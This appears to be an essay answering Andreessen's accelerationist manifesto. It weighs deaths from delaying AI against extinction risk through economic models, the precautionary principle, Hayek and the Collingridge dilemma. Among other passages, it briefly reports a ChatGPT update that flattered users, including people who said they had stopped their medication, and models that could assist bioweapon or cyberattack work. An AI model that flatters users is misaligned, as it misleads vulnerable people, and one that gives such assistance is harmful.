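In English law, murder requires an intent to kill or to cause serious injury. Most American states also count as murder some killings that show extreme indifference to human life, such as firing a gun into a crowded room. One test of intent is whether the plan fails if the victim survives, as a poisoner's does. A delay to AI would not fail if every patient waiting for an AI-designed drug recovered without it, and the people who caused the delay would be glad.

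People who slow AI may well foresee that some patients will die. But officials who set a speed limit of 70 miles an hour instead of 50 also foresee deaths, and so do doctors who give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a little instead of to one who needs it all. People judge such decisions by whether there was a good enough reason for them. The same test applies under the American rule on extreme indifference, which covers only people who take risks they can't justify.

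The same accusation can also be made against companies that release AI. A company that releases an AI while believing it has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone is accepting more than 80 million expected deaths. If accepting foreseen deaths is murder, the company is guilty too, and its case is worse because its own product would kill people.

A weaker charge than killing can still be justified. People who delay a life-saving technology for a bad reason, or who never ask how many deaths the delay will cause, are to blame for a serious harm, as drug regulators are when they think only about avoiding scandal. Whether supporters of a restriction on AI deserve this charge depends on how the deaths caused by the delay compare with the deaths it prevents.

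### A year's delay against a catastrophe

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or 62 million a year in a world of about 8.2 billion. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths, or 0.76 percent of everyone alive. An AI that killed everyone would kill all 8.2 billion. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.76 percentage points, for instance from 10 percent to 9. If AI would prevent only a tenth of all deaths, a reduction of less than 0.1 points would be enough.

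This calculation counts only people who are alive today. In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity spread to other galaxies, it could support enormous populations for billions of years, so each year of delay would prevent a vast number of possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should put safety far ahead of speed, because a delay would lose only a small part of the future and extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

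Andreessen can't easily reply that people who don't yet exist don't count. In his manifesto, he looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more and then to the settlement of other planets, and he says technology's ultimate mission is to advance life "both on Earth and in the stars". If those future people are a reason to build AI, they are a much stronger reason to keep it from destroying humanity.

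Other people can make that reply. Many philosophers think that an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born don't miss anything. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that on such a view speed matters as well as safety, because people alive now may die before the technology that would have saved them arrives. His argument also gives no reason to support a delay that doesn't make AI safer.

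### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much danger is worth accepting in order to become richer. In his first model, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption for ever. Society should stop when

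value of a year of life = g/δ

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. American estimates put the value of a life at around $10 million for a person with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life starts out worth about six years of consumption.

Suppose that growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent. Another year of AI brings each person a gain worth a tenth of a year's consumption. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is an average loss of 0.06 years' consumption. The gain is larger, so society should carry on. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the average loss equals the gain and society should stop.

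How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. For the value of a year of life to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must then grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth a year. The chance of surviving 40 years at a risk of 1 percent a year is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so under these assumptions society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

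If instead each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, which economists call a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. This value reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. Society should therefore stop after only four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

Earlier evidence that each doubling of income raises satisfaction by about the same amount suggests that satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, which has a curvature of 1. Macroeconomists often prefer a figure between 1 and 2. At 1.5, the same formula gives about eight years and a risk of 8 percent. Jones distrusts the logarithm because it implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction for the sake of unlimited wealth, a conclusion he finds unappealing.

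The annual risk matters even more than the curvature. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. That is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". The answer also varies with income. With a curvature of 2, people who consume half the American average would value a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would want to run the AI even at a risk of 2 percent.

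All these benefits are gains in consumption, so they don't help Andreessen's argument about deaths. Jones's second model, which allows for longer lives, helps it considerably. In this model, society must either accept or refuse a single immediate risk from AI. With a curvature of 2, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite wealth would justify only 7.1 percent, because the benefit of consumption has a ceiling. But if AI brings 10 percent growth and also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

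Simple division explains most of that jump. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and another 1 percent of people die each year, so a benefit loses 2 percent of its value for each year people wait. A benefit of one unit a year is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 units. If the death rate halves, the same benefit is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 units. A 25 percent chance of losing those 67 units leaves 50 on average, so people could accept that risk and expect to be no worse off.

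Jones also finds that if AI lengthens lives, giving more weight to future generations makes the acceptable risk much higher, because those generations would live longer too. With infinite wealth and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. This seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste", but Jones's model assumes that society must use AI now or never. If the same medicine could arrive 30 years later with less danger, future generations would lose very little by waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model, and a 2025 correction found that pausing was best in some cases.

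### When going faster is safer

All these calculations treat waiting as safe for humanity as a whole, even though individuals die in the meantime. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund focused on AI, dispute that waiting is safe. They point out that nuclear weapons and dangerous biotechnology already exist, so every year carries some chance of disaster.

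If that chance depends only on how advanced technology is, faster growth reduces the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage it has to pass through. If progress stops at a dangerous stage, a catastrophe will eventually happen. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The annual risk may therefore rise for a while and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

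In their worked example, the risk of extinction is now 0.1 percent a year, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving all the dangers that technology creates. Jumping ten years ahead raises this chance to about 65.7 percent. That gain is worth having, but if the jump also brought a one-off risk of more than 1.1 percent, for instance from careless AI development, humanity would be better off without the jump.

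Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "transition risk" for danger that comes from developing a technology rather than from already having it. Suppose a laboratory plans ten hazardous experiments. If each is equally dangerous whether the laboratory runs them over one year or ten, speed doesn't change the total risk. If hurried staff make more mistakes, going faster increases the risk. Speed can also help, since monitoring sewage for new diseases costs a country the same whether it is watching for leaks from one experiment or ten. People who want AI slowed mostly fear hurried mistakes, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that greater speed may raise the risk in that case.

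Their argument for speed also assumes that all technologies advance together, including the ones that protect people. Speeding up AI alone could bring forward a danger but not the defences against it. And they assume that governments will respond sensibly as people grow richer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, one participant objected that fear of rivals can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection is serious for AI because developers and governments often cite competition as a reason not to slow down.

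Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their paper doesn't support Andreessen's manifesto if he means that society should never give up much consumption for safety. One of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Some enthusiasts have gone further. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about the 2024 version, concluded that slowing AI might be the biggest risk of all. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, argued that people can't remove risk by waiting and have to outrun it. But it also quotes the revised version's warning that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

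### Surgery, and when to have it

Bostrom made a better case for speed in 2026 than Andreessen did in the manifesto. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, and people went on dying only at the rate of healthy twenty-year-olds, they would live for about another 1,400 years on average. People who want to live as long as possible should prefer building it now to never building it if

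(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97 percent.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is so much to gain. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. The threshold also assumes that the only alternative is never building it. In his other models, Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research continues and asks how long people should wait. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying during that year and missing the benefits. He finds that the best delay is often zero and usually less than ten years.

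But his model overstates the harm of short delays. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of them die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies only 0.76 percent, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. Suppose that AI now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best delay is eight months. With the actual death rate, adjusted as people grow older, it is about ten years.

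Bostrom's advice about when to pause doesn't depend on this assumption. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He would move quickly to that point and then wait some months or a few years before releasing the system widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Even this pause is a deceleration in Andreessen's sense. Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire. For example, if governments halt AI development while computer chips keep improving, progress may be dangerously sudden when it resumes.

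With better medicine, fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years and be less likely to die in that time than they now are in ten. He doesn't estimate how probable such medical progress is. But his calculation means governments could speed up medical AI and slow down more general systems without contradicting themselves.

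In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65. He is one of the living people whose interests Bostrom considers, so concern for future generations isn't the only reason to reject Bostrom's conclusion.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. Including future generations can change the answer a great deal, as the rough estimates below show. The column for people alive today uses Bostrom's formula with the actual death rate. The column for humanity's survival follows Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which weighs the danger of AI against the other dangers humanity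 faces while it waits. The estimates in that column assume that those other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, and that AI would end them if it went well.

| Risk of catastrophe if AI is launched now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | a tenth of its current level | about 10 years | about 29 years |
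| 20% | a hundredth of its current level | none | about 79 years |
| 20% | none | none | none |
| 2% | a tenth of its current level | none | about 7 years |

People may disagree about delaying AI because they disagree about the size of the risk, how much safer AI would become during the delay, or whether future people count. If waiting would make AI no safer, the choice is between building it now and never building it. On Bostrom's figures, people alive today should want it built now if the risk is below 97 percent and never built if the risk is higher. If waiting would make AI safer, but only slowly, the interests of present and future people conflict sharply.

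The waits for people alive today are short partly because the formula assumes that AI would cure ageing. If the benefits were smaller, people alive today should also wait longer. Both columns also assume that somebody can choose the launch date and that safety research continues until then. If a pause only gave the lead to a less careful developer, the risk might grow during the wait, and even people who care only about future generations would have reason to oppose the pause.

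## The precautionary principle and its critics

People who want AI slowed can't point to a catastrophe it has caused, so they have to justify restricting it before anyone has proof of the danger. Many of them rely on the precautionary principle. Andreessen calls the principle "deeply immoral", but at least three different rules go by that name, and his objections work well only against the strictest.

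### Three versions

Traditional German law let officials stop an activity that posed a danger, which meant they had to know enough to expect significant damage with high probability. In the 1970s the West German government added the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, for cases where officials had only a suspicion. Cousy (1996), in *The Precautionary Principle*, traces it to the government's 1971 environmental programme and to a 1976 report, which said that averting imminent dangers and repairing damage was not enough. Officials could already intervene if a factory's fumes were likely to poison the next village. The new principle also let them act if those fumes, mixed with smoke from other factories, might be killing a forest many miles away.

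Officials could not use the principle to ban whatever worried them. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists the promotion of innovation among the principle's original elements, along with a rule that the cost of a precaution should be proportionate to its likely benefit. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), a guide from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, the state may respond with anything from collecting information to a ban, but it first needs plausible or serious signs of a risk, which the polluter then has to rebut.

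In 1992 governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on a weaker version, Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, a government facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can still decline to act because the damage would be minor or the measure would cost too much.

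A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners went much further at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) was not binding on any government. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and doesn't mention what they would cost. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, and calls for open and democratic decisions that consider every alternative, including no action.

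Suppose a few studies suggest that a new pesticide kills bees. Under the Rio version, a government can't wait for conclusive studies if a cheap restriction would protect the bees. Under the German version, officials could restrict the pesticide and leave its maker to rebut the studies. Under the Wingspread version, the maker would have to prove the pesticide harmless before selling it, even if nobody had studied its effect on bees.

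The principle can also either permit regulation or require it. Morag-Levine (2014), in *The History of Precaution*, considers this distinction essential to understanding disputes between Europe and America. European regulators mostly use the principle as permission. For example, a European court upheld the European Union's ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to people. People who have sued to make European regulators take more precautions have nearly always lost.

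Even a precautionary principle that only permits regulation, without requiring it, can produce bad rules. In 1985 the EU banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, although a scientific working group had found that the hormones posed no risk to health. The United States and Canada suspected protectionism and won their case at the World Trade Organization, but the EU kept the ban. An example like this would have supported Andreessen's argument better than the history he chose.

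### Nuclear power and fire

His manifesto claims that the principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power". The claim has some basis, because *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) calls nuclear energy a "trigger" for the principle. West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 was the first German law to require precautions against harms that were improbable or poorly understood. But one of the act's stated aims was to promote nuclear power. Companies built 32 commercial reactors under it, and by 1999 nuclear power supplied almost 31 percent of Germany's electricity.

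Opponents of nuclear power later relied on the act in court and usually lost. The best-known case, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), began when a farmer sued over an experimental reactor less than a mile from his land. The court upheld the act, which let officials license a reactor even though nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. Under its reading of the act, the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability officials could accept. The Kalkar reactor still never operated, because the state government turned against the technology and refused the final licence.

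The claim fits the United States even less well. The long gap in American reactor building began in the late 1970s, but Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, dates the principle's first appearance in English to 1982. Andreessen could answer that American regulators were following the principle before it had an English name, but if so, nobody had to invent it to stop reactors.

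His other claim, that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, is a fair criticism of the Wingspread version, since nobody could have proved that fire would never hurt anyone. According to Winter, the German court saw the same problem 45 years before the manifesto, and held that a demand for absolute safety would rule out every official approval of technology, so citizens have to accept some remaining risk. Under the Rio version, a village could have kept its fires but moved them away from thatched roofs. Similarly, after the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament let Londoners go on lighting fires but made them rebuild in brick and stone.

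Precaution has also saved lives. In 1854 the London physician John Snow noticed that nearly everyone dying in a local cholera outbreak had drunk from the Broad Street pump, and he persuaded the authorities to remove its handle. Most experts thought cholera spread through the air, and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the cholera bacterium for another 30 years. The European Environment Agency points out that if Snow had been wrong, the neighbours would only have been annoyed. His decision was easy because cleaner piped water was available, but it would have been much harder if the pump had been the neighbours' only supply.

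The agency also looked for precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. It invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none convincing enough to include. That is weak evidence that such precautions are rare, partly because many of the agency's authors had worked for years on the hazards they described. Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues searched more systematically in 2007 and judged that only 4 of 88 alleged false alarms were genuine. But both searches counted only hazards that proved not to exist, so they would miss a mistake like Germany's closure of its reactors. The danger of an accident was real, but Germany replaced the reactors largely with something more dangerous.

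### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, built a general argument from this kind of mistake. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". It forbids any course of action that might do harm unless somebody can show that the harm is unlikely. But every course of action might do harm, including inaction, so it forbids all of them.

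The sweetener saccharin is an example. American food law prohibited additives that caused cancer in animals, and in 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Many diabetics objected because they would have had to give up sweet food or go back to sugar. A regulator applying the strong principle consistently would have to forbid saccharin because it might cause cancer, and forbid the ban because it might make diabetes worse. Congress blocked the ban, and scientists later found that saccharin causes cancer in rats by a process that doesn't occur in people.

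Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give clear guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They fear losses more than they regret missed gains, they worry about disasters that are easy to remember, and they tend to trust whatever seems natural. So they apply the principle to the risks of a new drug but forget the risks of leaving the disease untreated.

A supporter of the Wingspread version could reply that the burden of proof falls on people who propose an activity, and that refusing permission is not an activity. This produces a decision, but for a poor reason, since refusing a good drug can also kill patients. A supporter could also reply that regulators should compare the dangers on both sides and guard against the worse one. That is sensible, but it means weighing harms against benefits, which the strong principle was supposed to replace.

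Sunstein accepts the Rio version, and his objection doesn't apply to it, because it only prevents governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The German version also withstands the objection, because its rule of proportionality already requires officials to consider a precaution's drawbacks. But neither version gives much guidance on the difficult question about AI, which is how much to give up to avoid a catastrophe of unknown probability.

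### Rules that favour going ahead

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky complained in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that regulators wanted "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until they know it is safe. People usually find out what is safe by trying things, so a ban on risky trials also prevents them from learning how to reduce risk. An activity can also be both dangerous and protective. Joggers, for example, are more likely to have a heart attack while they are running, but less likely to have one overall. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, which he thought wealth and experience provide better than prediction does.

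The philosopher Robert Goodin had argued that trial and error is appropriate only if the errors are small and people can quickly notice and correct them. Wildavsky answered that people can keep errors small by starting with small trials. This is true of most machines, because an engineer can test one valve before installing a thousand, but even a small trial with a contagious virus can end in a large error. Wildavsky himself allowed that people should take precautions when they can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

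The philosopher Max More proposed the "proactionary principle" in 2004, which places a high value on the freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone who proposes a restriction should use the available science, count the benefits people would lose, and keep the restriction proportionate to both the probability and the size of the harm. The German version of the precautionary principle also includes proportionality, so the two are closer than their names suggest. The main difference is that More puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Because he multiplies probability by size, his principle could even justify severe restrictions on AI to avoid a small chance of extinction.

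The policy analyst Adam Thierer set out a simpler rule, permissionless innovation, in a 2014 book of that name. New technology is legal by default, and governments deal with problems as they appear, mainly through lawsuits and existing laws. Thierer makes an exception for harms that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Requiring harm to be immediate is a mistake, because asbestos would not have qualified for the exception during the decades it was killing people. Without that requirement, the exception would cover much of what worries people about AI, and the dispute would be about how much evidence a government needs before applying it.

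The physicist David Deutsch questions whether avoiding innovation ever makes a society safer. A reader defending Andreessen on a progress-studies forum quotes Deutsch's argument from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch argues that many past civilisations failed because they were poor and ignorant, so avoiding innovation made them less safe. He adds that we can't be sure our own knowledge has fewer gaps, and concludes that if we want a policy that has always worked, we should choose innovation.

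Deutsch is right that standing still is dangerous for people who don't know what will threaten them next. A society without telescopes can't see an asteroid coming. But none of the civilisations he has in mind could have built something that killed everyone, so we can learn little from their experience about how to handle such a thing. His point about ignorance also applies to his own advice, because if our knowledge has dangerous gaps, one of them may concern the AI we are about to switch on. His argument supports learning as fast as possible, which is compatible with studying a dangerous technology for a while before using it widely.

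### Avoiding the worst outcome

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases where it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He takes three conditions for such cases from John Rawls: the people deciding don't know the probabilities or have good reason to distrust them, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, so that nobody can stop a technology just by imagining a disaster.

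Gardiner's conditions avoid Sunstein's paralysis because they seldom all hold. They didn't for saccharin, since diabetics cared about having it and the worst outcome for users was not plainly worse than the alternative. For AI, nobody has reliable probabilities, and human extinction is unacceptable, but two other conditions are open to dispute. One is that people care little about what they would give up. While that may be true of a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country who has to wait another decade for AI, someone dying of cancer may care about getting it sooner more than anything else. The other is that the catastrophe is realistic, which many accelerationists deny.

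Other philosophers have challenged his account. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule captures good precaution and that the varied practices of navigators are a better guide. This is plausible, since a careful captain slows down in fog and carries lifeboats, and neither habit requires a theory of the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends extra concern for bad outcomes as a reasonable attitude to risk rather than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If that is right, precaution can make sense even when people know the odds, as it does when they insure their houses against fire.

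Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, made a more forceful argument with four co-authors in 2014. They distinguish harm that stays local from "ruin", which spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. A gambler who risks everything on each bet will eventually lose it, however good the odds. If an activity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing ruin each time, the chance of surviving a thousand repetitions is about 37 percent, and for five thousand it is less than 1 percent. They conclude that an activity which might cause global ruin should go ahead only if it is nearly certain to be safe. They don't apply this to nuclear power on a modest scale, because the damage from a reactor accident is local.

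The arithmetic is correct but assumes that the risk never falls. If people learned enough from each repetition to halve the risk of the next one, the total risk would stay below 0.2 percent. If ruin counts as infinitely bad, Sunstein's objection applies again, because doing without AI might also lead to ruin, for instance through a pandemic that AI would have stopped. Taleb and his co-authors applied their rule to genetically modified crops, which farmers have now grown for about 30 years without anything like ruin. That doesn't refute a warning about a rare event, but it suggests that following their rule can mean giving up a lot because of a weak suspicion. Their argument is most persuasive as a reason to distinguish dangers that can spread without limit from other dangers.

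### Waiting for information

Economists have another reason for caution that doesn't depend on a special fear of catastrophe. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1974 that a government deciding whether to dam a valley can build the dam later but can't restore the valley once it has been flooded. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it should give some weight to keeping the choice open. Delay can also close off choices, as the loss of skilled reactor builders showed, so this argument supports risking whichever mistake is easier to reverse.

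Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it can't go back to the old technology. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Society can therefore gain by waiting, unlike in Jones's model, where the risk is known from the start.

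A simplified two-period example shows how it works. Suppose a new technology would be worth $10 billion more than the old one in the first period and $50 billion more in the second. There is a 10 percent chance it is dangerous, and everyone will find out at the end of the first period. If it is dangerous, an industry already using it can't stop and will lose $150 billion in the second period.

| Policy | Gain if safe (90%) | Gain if dangerous (10%) | Average gain |
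|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt at once | $60 billion | −$140 billion | $40 billion |
| Wait one period, then decide | $50 billion | 0 | $45 billion |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better than adopting at once, because it gives up only the first period's gain and avoids an average loss of $15 billion. Adopting at once is still far better than never adopting, which is the comparison accelerationists usually make. If the industry could go back to the old technology, adopting at once would be the best policy, with an average gain of $55 billion.

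Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. They assume that a more productive technology does more damage when it goes wrong. If the second period's gain and loss in the example both double, adopting at once yields $70 billion on average and waiting yields $90 billion, so the advantage of waiting grows from $5 billion to $20 billion. Companies won't wait voluntarily if the damage falls mostly on other people, because they would give up the first period's profit and get little in return.

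The result depends heavily on whether people learn while they wait. If they learned nothing and adopted the technology in the second period anyway, the average gain would be only $30 billion, and they should have adopted it at once. Wildavsky would say that people learn mainly by using things, and the example can be changed to reflect this. If a tenth of the industry adopts the technology first, and that reveals whether it is dangerous, the average gain is $44.5 billion, nearly as much as when people learn this without using the technology. But this assumes that a small trial can do only a tenth of the damage. If the trial can do all the damage, the average gain falls to $31 billion.

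In the full model, people grow more confident gradually, so the best policy is to adopt the technology first where it would do little damage and later where it could do more. A government might allow AI in accounting long before allowing it to run a power grid. The model shows that a person can expect enormous benefits from AI and still want to go slowly, a position the manifesto doesn't allow for. It doesn't show how fast anyone should adopt AI today, because nobody knows the real probabilities or losses.

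### A flattering chatbot and a dangerous recipe

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and made it excessively flattering. The model praised bad business ideas and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Users complained at once, and within four days OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

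Permissionless innovation works reasonably well here. Millions of users found the fault faster than a regulator could have, and OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone. Under the Wingspread version, the company would have had to prove in advance that the update couldn't harm anybody, which is impossible. The same demand would block updates that make the chatbot safer. Still, flattery can do permanent harm to a vulnerable person. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they say ChatGPT encouraged, and withdrawing a feature doesn't help them. This is a good reason to take modest precautions, such as delaying a launch when expert testers have doubts, but it doesn't justify requiring a license for every new feature.

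In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. It released the model anyway, but with filters against dangerous biological questions and stronger protection against theft of the model. It said it had not established that the model needed these safeguards.

Waiting for harm would be reckless here, because the first clear evidence might be an epidemic, and no lawsuit could compensate the victims. A small trial wouldn't help much either, since one malicious user may be enough to cause one. Permissionless innovation is acceptable here only with Thierer's exception for catastrophes, and only if a government can apply that exception before it has proof. The Wingspread version fails again, because no developer can prove that a model which understands biology will never help a murderer. Banning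 all such models would also take them away from people who design vaccines.

The German version of the principle is a better guide. It holds that plausible signs of danger are enough to justify action, and that officials should tolerate less risk because the possible harm is so great, but that the response should still be proportionate. That supports testing before release, filters, and keeping the model on the company's own servers. The company can remove unnecessary filters in an afternoon, but it can't add them to a model it has already published for anyone to download.

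One drawback of these measures is that filters sometimes refuse to answer legitimate biologists. Accelerationists can also fairly ask how much help a model provides beyond textbooks and search engines. Developers can measure this by giving some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then comparing how well each group plans a harmless task that requires similar skills. The case for restrictions weakens if the groups do equally well, but if the volunteers with the model do much better, the developer has evidence of danger without waiting for an epidemic.

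## Can governments judge new technology? Knowledge, capture and China

The German version of the precautionary principle depends on officials who can recognise a plausible danger and respond in proportion to it. Accelerationists doubt that governments can do this. They argue that officials know too little about technology, that large companies will bend the rules in their own favour, and that China will overtake any country that restrains its own development of technology.

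### Hayek and the price of tin

The argument about officials' knowledge comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), a paper against central planning. A planner could work out the best use of a country's resources only with all the relevant facts, which nobody can give him. For example, a manager knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper knows that a vessel is leaving half empty. Such facts change daily and are too specific to appear in statistics.

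Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know about the mine, and they don't need to.

In his manifesto, Andreessen turns this into the claim that the centre "knows nothing". Hayek was more careful, and allowed that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge. He added that somebody still has to choose the experts, and that scientific knowledge is only a small part of what an economy uses. Whether an AI model can help someone make a virus is largely a scientific question, so it falls under Hayek's exception.

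Prices also carry little information about hazards of this kind. The danger to other people is an externality, so a model's price need not change even if its makers learn that it could help to start an epidemic. The closest thing to a market price for danger is an insurance premium. Insurers can price house fires because they have seen so many, but in the 1950s they would not fully cover American nuclear reactors. Congress had to limit the owners' liability in 1957 before companies would build them. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its value or a hundred times.

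In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek gave factory smoke as an example of harm that prices don't capture, and he thought competition could survive rules on poisonous substances. His argument about knowledge is more useful as advice on how to write rules than as a case against them. American regulators once made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, points out that a single target for the whole plant would have reduced pollution just as much at far lower cost. Plant managers knew which chimneys were cheapest to clean, and the regulators didn't. Similarly, a government could limit how much help a model may give a would-be poisoner and let developers decide how to meet that limit.

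Developers often know more about a model's dangers than buyers or officials do, because they have the training data, the internal test results and the records of what went wrong. That is a reason to leave technical choices to them, but not to trust them to report bad news that would delay a launch. A disclosure rule addresses the problem directly by giving outsiders some of this information.

Officials can also learn something about AI models by testing them. In 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It helped to develop attacks on computer systems, and its safeguards didn't stop it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most customers would never have noticed this, since they don't ask for such help. But the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation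 (CAISI), based its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and warned that the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even well-informed officials have trouble timing regulation. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have limited cars, but few people foresaw the traffic jams or the suburbs. By 1960 these effects were obvious, but millions of people needed cars to get to work.

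Accelerationists usually stress the first half of the dilemma, and there is good evidence for it. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it concentrated on systems built for particular purposes, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. But people who say governments should wait until the harms are clear ignore the second half.

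AI makes the dilemma worse because both halves can apply at once. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and companies have reorganised their work around them, so AI in general is becoming hard to restrict. Yet each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't, and nobody fully knows its effects.

Collingridge advised governments to expect mistakes and to prefer decisions they could correct at little expense. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, his advice favours early measures that cost little and make later control easier, such as incident reports and outside tests, over no rules or a detailed code written before governments understand the technology.

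### Baptists and bootleggers

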